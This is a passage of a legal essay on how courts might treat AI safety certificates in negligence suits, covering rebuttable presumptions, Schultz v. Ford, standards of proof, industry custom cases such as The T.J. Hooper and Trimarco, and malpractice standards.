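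California uses both theories. Section 601 of its Evidence Code divides rebuttable presumptions into two classes according to why they exist. If a presumption serves no public policy beyond helping to decide the case, section 603 (2019) makes it a presumption affecting the burden of producing evidence. One example is the presumption that money one person delivers to another was owed (2010). Under section 604, such a presumption stops applying, as Thayer proposed, once the opponent introduces evidence that would support a contrary finding, although the jury may still draw any appropriate inference.

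If the presumption serves some wider policy, such as the validity of marriages or the stability of titles to property, section 605 makes it a presumption affecting the burden of proof. Section 606 (2019) then requires the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is untrue, as Morgan wanted.

A presumption from AI certification would most likely belong in the wider-policy class, because McNerney and Fathom proposed one mainly to encourage developers to seek independent assessments. Fathom also complained that jurors lack technical expertise, and although that concerns how courts decide individual cases, it was not the scheme's main purpose. The legislature could also settle the classification in the statute. SB 813's abandoned presumption looked much more like Thayer's kind, because it gave way to any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

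However, the classification would make little difference for a certified developer. Section 606 would require the woman with liver failure to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, but section 521 of the same code already requires her to prove that.

### A presumption for the party without the burden

Thayer and Morgan were mainly concerned with presumptions that help the party with the burden of proof. The person hit by the truck had to prove permission, and the presumption supplied it. But a presumption of reasonable care helps the developer, who never had to prove it.

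At trial, the plaintiff presents her evidence first. If she has no evidence of carelessness, she loses whether or not the model was certified.

If the woman's lawyers produce the internal dosing test, she meets her burden of production. Under Thayer's theory, the test also rebuts the presumption, because evidence of carelessness is evidence against the presumed fact. This happens before the developer's lawyers have had a chance to prove that the model was certified.

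Morgan's theory does not help the developer either. It would give the woman the burden of persuading the jury that the developer was careless, but she already has that burden. If the jurors cannot decide, she loses with or without the presumption.

The table shows who would win on the question of care. The last column applies if a statute requires clear and convincing evidence of carelessness to rebut the presumption.

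| Jurors' estimate of the chance that the developer was careless | No presumption | Thayer's theory | Morgan's theory | Clear and convincing evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 50 per cent | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 60 per cent | Woman | Woman | Woman | Developer |
| 95 per cent | Woman | Woman | Woman | Woman |

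The first three columns are identical. The presumption changes the result only when the legislature raises the standard of proof, and then only for a plaintiff whose case is fairly strong but falls short of the higher standard. California already presumes that the person named on a property's title is its full owner, and section 662 (2009) requires clear and convincing proof to rebut that presumption.

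A legislature can also restrict the kind of evidence that counts. Ohio's bill would do so with its list, which omits ordinary carelessness. Texas also limits the grounds of rebuttal for products that meet federal safety standards, as several car cases show. The strength of Ohio's presumption comes mostly from its list and its higher standard of proof, rather than from the word "presumption" itself.

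The remaining option is for the judge to tell the jurors about the presumption and hope it influences them. In a case about the roof of a Ford Explorer, the Indiana courts disagreed about whether a judge could do this.

### *Schultz v. Ford*

On 30 December 1997, Richard Schultz was driving his 1995 Ford Explorer near Lowell, Indiana. He had slowed after noticing ice at the roadside, but on a gradual curve the car hit a patch of black ice and slid off the road. It crossed a ditch, struck an embankment and rolled over at about 15 to 17 miles an hour. The roof collapsed a foot and broke his neck, leaving him quadriplegic. He and Gail Schultz sued Ford, alleging that it had designed the roof negligently and that the design was defective.

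Ford replied that the car met Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 216, which allowed a roof to move no more than 127 millimetres under a force of one and a half times the car's unloaded weight. Compliance mattered because of a 1995 Indiana statute, passed after manufacturers complained that courts gave them too little credit for meeting government standards. The statute created a "rebuttable presumption" that a product was not defective and that its manufacturer was not negligent if the product complied with an applicable federal or state standard.

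The Schultzes objected to any mention of this presumption in the jury instructions, but the trial judge included it in Instruction 23. Under that instruction, Ford had to prove compliance by a preponderance of the evidence. If it did, the jurors "may presume" that Ford was not negligent and that the Explorer was not defective. The Schultzes could rebut the presumption with "evidence tending to show" a defect. After an eight-week trial, the jury found for Ford.

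The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. In *Richard & Gail Schultz v. Ford Motor Co*, Chief Judge Kirsch (2005) held that the instruction misstated the statute. The legislature had created a presumption, which is mandatory until rebutted, but the words "may presume" described only an inference. Kirsch called the statutory presumption a "legislative fiction" that was based on policy and did not follow logically from compliance. Its purpose was to guide the judge, and it was not evidence for the jury.

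Kirsch relied on the evidence scholar J. Alexander Tanford, who pointed out that the statute relieved manufacturers of a burden of proof they had never had, and that plaintiffs would rebut the presumption simply by presenting their own case. Tanford concluded that the presumption "has no practical effect" at trial.

Ford argued that any mistake was therefore harmless. Kirsch disagreed because of how Ford's lawyer had used the instruction in closing argument. The lawyer told the jurors that their legislature had decided that a car meeting the standard was not defective, and that "us Hoosiers" would presume the manufacturer was not negligent. The lawyer also asked how meeting an objective standard could be anything other than reasonable care, and answered, "That's Instruction 23."

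The Indiana Supreme Court restored Ford's victory in December 2006. Sullivan wrote for a unanimous court that both sides had "respectable arguments" about the statute, but that the sentence about continuing effect decided the matter. The court had added that sentence because Thayer's rule could prevent jurors from giving effect to the policy behind a presumption. A judge could therefore give a presumption continuing effect by telling jurors that they "may infer" the presumed fact once one side had proved the basic fact.

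That holding follows neither Thayer's theory nor Morgan's. The presumption survives contrary evidence as a permissible inference that the judge mentions to the jurors, who are free to ignore it, but it does not move the burden of persuasion. *Presumptions: 350 Years of Confusion and It Has Come to This*, a later survey, describes presumptions as confused devices that shift burdens and let judges comment on the value of evidence. After *Schultz*, Indiana's compliance presumption mainly lets the judge comment on the value of evidence at trial.

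Sullivan acknowledged that the presumption was odd, since the Schultzes already had to prove negligence and a defect. Even so, he thought the instruction was a proper way to recognise the legislature's policy. His reasoning explains why a judge might mention compliance to the jury, but not how much difference the legislature wanted it to make.

The court also had to deal with the word "presume", which many commentators wanted judges to avoid because jurors might think the law had already decided the question. Sullivan agreed that "infer" or "assume" might have been better but thought a typical juror would have understood "presume" the same way. He also considered the instruction balanced because it told jurors the Schultzes could rebut the presumption. Read literally, the instruction required so little of the Schultzes that eight weeks of evidence must have been enough. But the jurors also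 heard Ford's lawyer describe it as the legislature's answer to the case.

Finally, the Schultzes argued that federal law prevented Indiana from giving compliance this effect. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. Sullivan held that this provision stopped the federal statute from creating a defence but left states free to decide how much weight to give compliance in their own courts.

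### The presumption before and during trial

Tanford accepted that the presumption helps manufacturers seek summary judgment, a ruling before trial that the case does not need a jury. In Indiana, the party asking for summary judgment must first show that there is no genuine dispute about the facts. Kirsch explained that a manufacturer previously had no way to show this on the question of care. Now it can prove compliance, and the plaintiff has to respond with evidence. The advantage would be smaller in federal court, where a defendant can often obtain summary judgment by pointing out that the plaintiff has no evidence on an essential point.

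Plaintiffs may not need much evidence at that stage. Jeter's *15 years of court interpretation on presumption and products liability* describes a driver who sued General Motors because his airbag had not inflated. GM showed that the car was certified to the federal crash standard and argued that only an expert could rebut the presumption. The court accepted the testimony of a mechanic who had spent 13 hours repairing the car. But Jeter, who practises at a firm that defends manufacturers, calls the presumption a "significant barrier" and cites a 2013 case in which a pesticide maker won summary judgment because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved its product.

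A plaintiff can also argue that the presumption never arose. In *Wade v. Terex-Telelect*, a worker fell from a bucket attached to a truck and blamed a liner that covered its interior step. The manufacturer's experts testified that the bucket met the applicable standards. The court held that this testimony did not support an instruction on the presumption, because none of those standards dealt with interior steps. The Ohio AI bill would allow a similar argument, because it requires that the injury come from a risk the certifier had verified.

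If an Indiana court treated a chatbot as a product, its developer might be able to use the 1995 statute without any new AI law. The developer would have to comply with a standard that a federal or Indiana authority had established, adopted or approved, so a private certifier's own checklist would not be enough. In the woman's case, the judge could then tell the jurors that they may infer reasonable care from compliance, and her lawyers would ask them to infer the opposite from the 60 bad answers.

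The exact wording of such an instruction might matter. In *What is the proper jury instruction on the state-of-the-art presumption?*, Lienhoop, a defence lawyer, advises lawyers to use "infer" after *Schultz* and proposes asking jurors whether the plaintiff has proved that her evidence "overcomes the inference" of no negligence. That keeps the ordinary standard of proof but could make jurors feel that the plaintiff starts at a disadvantage. Indiana's model instruction on *res ipsa loquitur*, which Lienhoop also quotes, is more neutral and tells jurors to consider the inference with all the other evidence.

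Nobody seems to have tested how much these differences affect verdicts. Kirsch assumed that Instruction 23 had influenced the jury, but Indiana's appeal courts have to assume that when an instruction misstates the law. Sullivan's view of how a typical juror would understand "presume" also had no experimental evidence behind it. Morgan's advisers wanted judges never to use the word in front of a jury because it carried "unpredictable connotations to different minds". An experiment could give mock jurors the same evidence about the Explorer's roof and vary only the instruction, so that one group hears "presume", another hears "infer" and a third hears nothing about an inference or a presumption.

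## How much a certificate proves and how much can outweigh it

Jurors need some idea of how much a certificate proves, whether the judge tells them to "presume" reasonable care from it or only to "infer" it. The certificate's weight depends on how often careful developers get one compared with careless developers. If a certifier passes everybody who applies, its certificate is no evidence of care.

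### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 developers apply to a certifier, 20 per cent of them are careless, and the certifier passes 90 per cent of the careful developers and 30 per cent of the careless ones. It then issues 7,200 certificates to careful developers and 600 to careless ones, so the chance that a certified developer is careless is 600 in 7,800, or 7.7 per cent.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false. For the claim that a developer is careless, the certificate's ratio is 30 per cent divided by 90 per cent, or one-third. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, a ratio above 1 supports it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. The rule for combining evidence is:

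odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 4 (2,000 careless developers to 8,000 careful ones), and the certificate lowers them to 1 to 12.

Now suppose that lawyers search the developers' files for safety warnings that staff ignored. They find one at 40 per cent of careless developers and at 2 per cent of careful ones, since even a good firm sometimes loses track of a report. The warning's ratio is 20, which raises the odds of carelessness from 1:12 to 20:12. Among the certified developers, 240 careless and 144 careful ones have an ignored warning, so the chance that a certified developer with one is careless is 62.5 per cent. That is enough for a preponderance of the evidence but probably not for clear and convincing evidence.

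A laxer certifier might pass 80 per cent of careless developers and the same 90 per cent of careful ones. The ratio of these pass rates is eight-ninths, so a certified developer has an 18 per cent probability of being careless, barely below the original 20 per cent. Evidence that the developer ignored a warning raises the probability to 82 per cent.

The table also shows how strong the evidence against a developer would have to be. It sets the threshold for clear and convincing evidence at 75 per cent, which is roughly the figure judges give.

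| | Chance of carelessness before the warning | Chance after the warning | Ratio needed to reach 50 per cent | Ratio needed to reach 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 20% | 83% | 4 | 12 |
| Strict certifier | 7.7% | 62.5% | 12 | 36 |
| Lax certifier | 18% | 82% | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The strict certificate is useful evidence mainly because careless developers often fail to get one. If the strict certifier passed every careful developer instead of 90 per cent of them, its ratio would only fall from 0.33 to 0.30. A developer who relies on a certificate should therefore try to show that the certifier rejects applicants for good reasons. AI certification is too new for anyone to know how many careless developers pass. A regulator could estimate this by sending certifiers models with planted faults.

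### What the sum leaves out

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that careless developers with certificates are as likely to have ignored a warning as careless developers without them, and that the same is true of careful developers.

That may well be false. A certifier that reads internal test results will refuse some developers because they ignored warnings, so fewer of the careless developers it passes will have done so. If lawyers found a warning at only 20 per cent of certified careless developers, the ratio would fall to 10 and the chance of carelessness to 45 per cent, and the plaintiff would lose. But the certifier's checks might also reduce the figure for careful developers, perhaps from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The ratio would then be 40 and the chance of carelessness 77 per cent.

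The starting figure of 20 per cent is also doubtful. It describes all certificate applicants, but defendants are developers whose products have allegedly hurt somebody, and they may be more careless on average. A firm can also take great care over cyberattacks and very little over drug doses, and a jury has to judge its care over the precaution that mattered in the case.

Courts do not decide cases by calculations like these, and many lawyers think they should not. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes the debate. Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that mathematics can help reveal the truth at trial but can also overwhelm the other evidence. Judge Posner thought numerical estimates were useful to investors, gamblers and scientists but unlikely to help a jury. Richard Wright, the critic of the Hand formula, argues that standards of proof concern degrees of belief, not statistical probability.

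The danger in an AI case is false precision. No witness could say that careful developers ignore warnings 2 per cent of the time, and a juror who heard "62.5 per cent" might forget that it rests on guesses. The calculation is more useful for showing lawyers what to ask about, such as the certifier's failure rate and whether the certifier saw the warning.

Judges have occasionally relied on numbers. A woman robbed on a street in Washington identified a boy from a photograph and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. In 2004 an appeal court overturned the finding that he was guilty, partly because judges in an earlier survey had said that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

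### What judges and jurors think the standards mean

State courts define clear and convincing evidence in much the same words as the Ninth Circuit's model instruction. In *Conservatorship of O.B.*, Cantil-Sakauye (2020) wrote for the California Supreme Court that such evidence makes a fact "highly probable". In *In re Z.C.* (2023), the Supreme Court of Ohio repeated a definition that requires "a firm belief or conviction", though not proof beyond reasonable doubt. An Ohio court would probably use that definition when applying the Ohio General Assembly's AI bill.

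Surveys that ask judges to express clear and convincing evidence as a percentage have produced fairly similar averages. The federal judges McCauliff surveyed in the early 1980s averaged 75 per cent, and 111 of the 170 who answered chose 70 to 80 per cent, according to Schwartz and Seaman's *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* (2013). The 124 judges in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, nearly all from state trial courts, averaged 73.4 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and 54.4 per cent for a preponderance.

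Individual judges' answers differed from the averages. Thirty-one of the federal judges put clear and convincing evidence at 65 per cent or lower, so some of them might have accepted the 62.5 per cent in the invented example. Another 28 chose 85 per cent or more and would have rejected even the 82 per cent.

There is less evidence about jurors, and it is more worrying for plaintiffs. In a study from the early 1970s, the median juror thought a preponderance required 75 per cent certainty, while the median judge said 54 per cent. In a later survey of jurors from civil trials in Wyoming, 38 per cent were sure or fairly sure, wrongly, that the plaintiff had to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. These studies covered only 69 and 68 jurors, but if their results are even roughly right, a plaintiff with a 62.5 per cent case could lose under the ordinary standard too.

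Jurors may also not respond to the difference between the standards. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors, found that stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs when the instructions expressed them as probabilities. Purely verbal definitions, which courts use, did not have the intended effect.

In an experiment on patents, Schwartz and Seaman did find that verbal instructions had an effect. A patent resembles a certificate in that a government examiner grants it and a court must then presume it valid. In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a challenger must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, even if the examiner never saw that evidence. Microsoft had argued that i4i's patent was invalid because i4i sold software containing the invention more than a year before applying. i4i had not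 told the examiner about the sale. The Court acknowledged that an official judgment "may lose significant force" when the official lacked material facts, and said that judges could point this out to jurors.

In the experiment, 500 American adults read a short account of a dispute over a golf ball patent. The challenger had found an earlier patent for a similar ball that the examiner did not know about. Each participant received one of three instructions:

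| Instruction | Participants who found the patent invalid |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 27.1% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 38.3% |
| Clear and convincing evidence, which is easier to provide when the examiner did not consider the earlier patent | 43.6% |

The higher standard cut successful challenges by about 11 percentage points, but adding one sentence about the examiner cancelled the effect. The gap between 38.3 and 43.6 per cent could be due to chance. Participants seemed to understand the task, since only 25 gave a probability that clearly conflicted with their verdict. But they answered online and alone, without the discussion a real jury would have, and a pilot with 150 law students found no significant difference between the instructions.

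If jurors in AI cases behaved the same way, their verdict might depend heavily on whether the judge told them what the certifier had seen. Lawyers for the woman with liver failure would want an instruction that the certifier never saw the 60 bad answers, if that was true.

### Who bears the mistakes

Suppose each of the 384 certified developers with an ignored warning has injured one person, who sues. In every case, the jurors correctly put the chance of carelessness at 62.5 per cent. Under the ordinary standard, all 384 plaintiffs win, and 144 careful developers wrongly have to pay. If the standard requires 75 per cent, all 384 plaintiffs lose, and 240 people injured by careless developers get nothing. The higher standard protects the careful developers but increases the number of wrong verdicts from 144 to 240.

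A legislature might still prefer that result if it thought wrongly blaming a developer was much worse than leaving a victim without compensation. Let D be the harm from making a careful developer pay, V the harm from refusing compensation to a careless developer's victim, and p the probability that the developer was careless. Deciding for the plaintiff does less expected harm when

p × V > (1 − p) × D

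If wrongly blaming a developer is as bad as wrongly clearing one, p, the probability that the developer acted unreasonably, has to exceed 50 per cent to overcome the presumption. A threshold of 75 per cent minimises the expected harm only if wrongly blaming a developer is three times as bad as wrongly clearing one.

American courts start by assuming that the two mistakes are equally bad. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay, Justice Kavanaugh explained that the preponderance standard lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". Courts use a higher standard if a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases such as when the government wants to take away a person's citizenship. Of these exceptions, only the one for statutes fits an injury claim against an AI developer, so a bill that doesn't specify a standard,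 like Minnesota's, would probably leave the preponderance standard in place.

The calculation above treats the number of lawsuits as fixed. In practice, a higher standard would also change which victims could find a lawyer and how many cases settled. Developers might also take less care if they expected to lose fewer cases.

### The argument over the threshold

The lowest plausible threshold is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the developer was careless. Its supporters can point out that jurors would still see the certificate and could give it whatever weight it deserves, so the presumption only needs to dispose of unsupported claims.

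The objection is that those claims would fail anyway, so a developer gains little legally by opening its records to a certifier. An evidence treatise that Sullivan quoted in *Schultz* also says that jurors may overlook a weak inference unless the judge mentions it. But a judge can mention a certificate to the jury without making the plaintiff prove more, as the Indiana court allowed for Ford's safety standard.

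Under a preponderance threshold, the plaintiff has to persuade jurors that, taking the certificate into account, the developer was more likely than not careless. As with Thayer's and Morgan's theories, the verdict should usually be the same as under the lower threshold. The argument for the preponderance threshold is that making a careful developer pay is about as bad as leaving a victim of carelessness uncompensated, and that jurors can judge how good a certificate is. If both are true, the ordinary standard produces the fewest mistakes.

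Fathom's complaint that inexpert jurors judge with hindsight is a reason to doubt the claim about jurors, but raising the standard of proof is a crude remedy. It doesn't help jurors understand a certificate, and it hurts plaintiffs whose best evidence involves no hindsight. The woman's lawyers, for example, would rely on a test the developer ran before anyone was injured.

Supporters of requiring clear and convincing evidence argue that a specialist body has examined the model in detail, so jurors who know less should not overrule it unless its mistake is plain. They also argue that developers need a reward for volunteering for certification. The company i4i argued similarly that the high standard in patent cases respected the patent office's judgment and encouraged innovation.

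One weakness of this argument is that it counts the certificate twice. In the invented example, the strict certificate already reduced the chance of carelessness from 83 to 62.5 per cent. Raising the threshold to 75 per cent as well gives the developer a further advantage that the certificate's value as evidence cannot justify. The justification would have to be the need to attract volunteers.

Patents also show that legal protection can be stronger than the scrutiny behind it warrants. *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites an estimate that an examiner spends an average of 18 hours on a patent over two or three years. An AI certifier might spend far longer, but it would be a private body that might depend on developers for its income.

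One of Morgan's reasons for a presumption against railways was access to evidence. The same reason counts against a higher standard of proof here, because the injured person would have to meet it and can see far less of the evidence than the developer can.

The employees in the overtime case similarly argued that their employer should meet a higher standard of proof because it controlled much of the evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. On that reasoning, a plaintiff cannot expect a court to lower the standard for her just because the developer has the documents. But the decision doesn't support raising the standard in the developer's favour either. Discovery reduces the imbalance in access to evidence, though it cannot produce test results that nobody recorded.

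On these arguments, the ordinary standard is the better default. Requiring clear and convincing evidence is easiest to defend when the certifier saw the evidence the plaintiff relies on and still passed the model. A legislature could limit the higher standard to that situation and apply the ordinary one to evidence the certifier never saw, which would give developers a reason to show certifiers their worst results.

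Microsoft proposed a similar split for patents. The Court was reluctant to accept a standard that might vary within a single lawsuit. In an AI case, the parties would also argue about what the certifier had seen. A sentence in the jury instructions might have nearly the same effect, as it did in Schwartz and Seaman's experiment.

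## When industry custom sets the standard of care

A developer that holds a certificate will probably also argue that it did what other AI developers do. In most negligence cases, industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. Medicine has long been the main exception, because courts let the profession's customs define what care was due. The difference also matters for certificates, because a certificate based on what developers already do proves little more than that its holder follows custom.

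### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next morning, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit found that neither barge was fit for the voyage, because the pumps failed on both. The harder question was whether the tugs should have taken shelter.

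Four other tows had done so, at least three of them after receiving a weather forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received no forecast because the only radios on board were the men's private sets, which did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. The others left the matter to their crews, or may not have considered it at all.

Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the tugs liable. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, prepared for an economics course, reproduces his reasons. Hand accepted that careful behaviour is usually common behaviour, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Some precautions are so important that an industry cannot excuse itself by showing that nobody takes them. Hand weighed the low cost of a fairly reliable radio against the great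 protection it gave the barges, which is roughly the comparison that the Hand formula makes.

Lawyers often quote that passage, although Hand did not strictly need it to decide the case. He went on to write that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", because some tugs had them and some did not. Where practice is divided like this, Hand thought a court could say that the careful firms were right and the others "too slack".

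AI developers are more likely to face that second argument. Suppose two of the developer's six rivals in the liver failure case had linked their chatbots to a verified drug database. The developer could not claim that it had followed industry custom, and the woman's lawyers would argue that the two rivals had shown the link was feasible. The lawyers would still have to persuade the jury that the link was worth its cost, since the law does not require a precaution just because some companies take it.

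### When the plaintiff relies on custom

Custom can also help the injured person. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass bathtub door in his rented New York apartment when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, but it looked just like safety glass. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had been commonly used for bathtub enclosures since at least the early 1950s. The landlords' own managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords installing or replacing glass in these enclosures customarily used plastic or safety glass.

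The jury put Trimarco's loss at $400,000 and took off 40 per cent for his own carelessness. An intermediate court dismissed the case because nobody had warned the landlords about the door. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), the New York Court of Appeals held instead that the evidence of custom was enough to support the verdict. But it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to doors installed before July 1973.

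The court gave three reasons why custom carries weight. It reflects the experience of many people, it shows that a precaution works in practice, and it gives everyone else in the business a chance to learn about it. A custom need not be universal, but it must be "fairly well defined" and belong to the same line of business, so that the defendant knew or should have known of it. Even then, the jurors must decide whether the custom is reasonable. The court quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually do it.

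The custom in *Trimarco* concerned new and replacement glass, but Trimarco's door was old and had never been replaced. The court let the jury decide whether safety glass had become so cheap and common that a once acceptable door was no longer acceptable. An AI developer could face the same question about a model it released before a safeguard became common and continued to offer afterwards. Adding a safeguard to a hosted chatbot may be easier than replacing glass in an apartment block, which would strengthen the plaintiff's argument.

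Plaintiffs usually need an expert to prove what an industry does. In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead*, which cites *Trimarco*, a New York court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had restricted the testimony of a consultant on sports and recreation safety. In an AI case, the natural experts would be people who have worked for other developers, but few of them may be free to talk.

### Why courts deferred to doctors

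A doctor accused of malpractice has traditionally had a much stronger argument from custom than a tug owner. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), New Jersey judges have for decades told jurors to measure a doctor against the knowledge and skill that the average physician normally has and uses. Jurors must take this standard from expert witnesses rather than work it out themselves, except where the mistake is obvious to anyone. Under a rule like this, a doctor who does what competent colleagues do has taken reasonable care, even if a juror thinks all of them should do more.

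Courts have deferred in this way partly because judges and jurors cannot easily tell good medicine from bad. Another reason is that doctors face a check on bad practice besides lawsuits. They belong to a licensed profession that regulates itself, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, so a medical board can discipline a careless doctor.

The most famous departure from the rule is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1974. A 32-year-old woman lost most of her sight to glaucoma after her eye doctors failed to test her for it. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that young had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent even though they had followed the custom of their specialty.

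*Helling* applies the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to medicine, and a 1998 Vermont decision cites the two together. But the argument for glaucoma testing was less clear than the argument for radios. If each test had cost $10, finding one case of glaucoma among patients of that age would have cost about $250,000. That might still be worth spending to save someone's sight, but specialists could sensibly disagree with a court about it.

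Few courts followed *Helling*, which the American Law Institute now calls "anomalous", but the Institute has moved some way in the same direction. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* summarises this as a "reasonable physician" test that custom informs but does not determine. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (*JAMA*, 2025) likewise describes a shift from customary practice towards "a more patient-centered concept of reasonable medical care".

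A standard based on what doctors usually do will in many cases lead to the same result as one based on what a competent doctor would have done. The two will differ when a whole specialty has kept up a habit that its better members would not defend.

The retreat from custom is incomplete. Philip Peters, a law professor, estimated that about 40 per cent of states used the language of reasonable care. New Jersey's highest court said in a footnote that custom is not conclusive when a risk is obvious and a precaution is available, but in a later case it returned to the phrase "accepted medical practice." According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported decision had examined the new restatement by March 2025. Hall, who helped draft the restatement, describes it in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* as a synthesis of existing law with very limited power to change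 it.

The restatement's rule on practice guidelines comes closest to the problem of AI certificates. If a doctor followed a guideline from an authoritative body, the jury may find reasonable care on that basis but does not have to. A patient cannot use the doctor's departure from a guideline to establish a breach. California's 2026 law on AI audits is similar in both respects, but it is milder on departures because a plaintiff can still rely on a developer's failure to meet a standard along with other evidence.

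### Whether AI developers resemble doctors

AI developers resemble doctors in that jurors find their work hard to judge, but the two differ in most other relevant ways. Nobody needs a licence to train a language model, and no professional board can stop a careless engineer from training another one. Hurwitz and Lu think these differences may make courts less willing to assume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable. They found no strong parallel to courts' deference to doctors in the technology cases they surveyed.

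They also discuss the harder case of the representatives whom medical device makers often send to advise surgeons during operations. The representative is not a doctor, so the professional standard seems not to fit. But the representative may know more about the device than anyone else in the room, and it is odd to leave the technical judgement to a jury because the expert has no licence. AI engineers are in much the same position, with technical expertise but no licence.

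Bryan Choi argues in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that a licence matters less than courts suppose, and proposes treating software developers as professionals under malpractice law. In Choi's view, courts defer to custom in medicine because the service is essential, mistakes can do serious harm, and experts disagree too much for a court to define one right way of working. Choi sees the same conditions in software. A malpractice standard would accept a range of methods but hold developers liable when they fell below the minimum that competent colleagues expect.

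Choi was less sure that the argument carries over to AI. *AI Malpractice* (2024) points out that society does not yet depend on AI services as it depends on medicine or ordinary software, so there is less reason to worry about discouraging people from providing them. Choi also expects machine learning experts to agree more over time than software engineers have. Where they agree, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care and would need a professional standard only for the remaining matters of judgement.

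The first of these points has weakened as more people have come to use AI at work and for advice about their health. But a malpractice standard also needs an established body of competent practice to measure the defendant against, and AI still has little of this. The woman's lawyers would need an expert to say that no competent developer would have released a chatbot with a 12 per cent error rate on questions about combining medicines. The developer's expert could answer that competent developers had never agreed on an acceptable rate. Under the ordinary rule, the jury could decide for itself that 12 per cent was too high.

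There is also less reason to trust the customs of AI companies. Doctors develop their habits by treating patients and seeing the results, and by reading a literature that records them. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom has authority because it reflects this sort of accumulated learning, of which a new industry has had little. Developers are racing each other to release models, and a custom that grew up under that pressure may show only which precautions they could all get away with skipping.

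### How courts have treated technical standards

Courts treat formal standards much like customs, even though a committee can write a standard before anybody follows it. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 cases that discuss industry standards and concluded that compliance is almost never conclusive. They found the cases by searching the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then reading the results to pick out decisions in which the standard mattered to the court's reasoning.

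Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised each case, and Hurwitz outlined the findings. They gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked it to look for further patterns. They also had it write a first draft of the survey and the part on AI, which Hurwitz then revised. The article discloses this and reproduces some of the prompts. In one, Hurwitz told the model that its draft contained at least one false citation and asked it to find an example.

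The article contains some errors, including a footnote that cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two unrelated decisions that the article cites correctly elsewhere. This is a reason to check any single case before relying on it, but it does little to weaken the main finding, which agrees with *The T.J. Hooper*, *Trimarco* and the older restatements. The survey's reliance on reported decisions is a more serious limit, because they leave out claims that plaintiffs dropped or settled cheaply because the defendant had met a standard. The survey is therefore good evidence of what judges say about compliance, but weaker evidence of how much compliance helps a defendant in practice.

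The article turns the cases into seven questions for a court to ask about any standard:

1. Is the claim for negligence or for a defective product, and if the latter, what kind of defect?
2. What is the standard supposed to prove? It might be that the defendant was careless, that a safer design was possible, or that the industry knew of a danger.
3. Who wrote it: a regulator, a standards body, or the company itself?
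4. Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
5. Did it exist at the time, or did it come later?
6. Is the real dispute about whether an expert witness used a reliable method?
7. Does a statute give the standard some greater effect, such as a presumption?

The weight an AI certificate deserves would often depend on the fourth question. Some courts have refused to let plaintiffs use workplace safety rules against the manufacturer of a machine, because those rules bind employers. In AI, one company may train a model, another may build an app on it, and a third may offer the app to patients. A certificate for the first company's training process is weak evidence about the third company's medical advice.

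The fifth question matters because AI standards change quickly. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a Mississippi court held that a 1975 engineering standard did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a more stable design had been feasible. The woman's lawyers could therefore use a 2027 standard to show that a developer could have linked its chatbot to a drug database in 2026, but they would need other evidence that the developer should have known to do so.

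### A partial shield and a partial sword

*Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025), a study of self-driving cars, describes much the same case law. In most states, compliance with standards helps a defendant and non-compliance helps a plaintiff, but neither is decisive. Marchant disagrees with more sceptical writers about what should happen next, arguing that courts should give private safety standards real weight and that state legislatures should pass laws to confirm that they count.

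Marchant supports giving carmakers credit in court for conforming to safety standards, mainly because they otherwise have little incentive to commit to them. Standards bodies have written several for self-driving cars, including UL 4600, which requires a written argument, backed by test results, that the car is acceptably safe. Experts from the car industry helped to write these standards, yet by mid-2025 no manufacturer had publicly promised to conform to any of them. Credit in court would also give jurors a benchmark in a field they do not understand.

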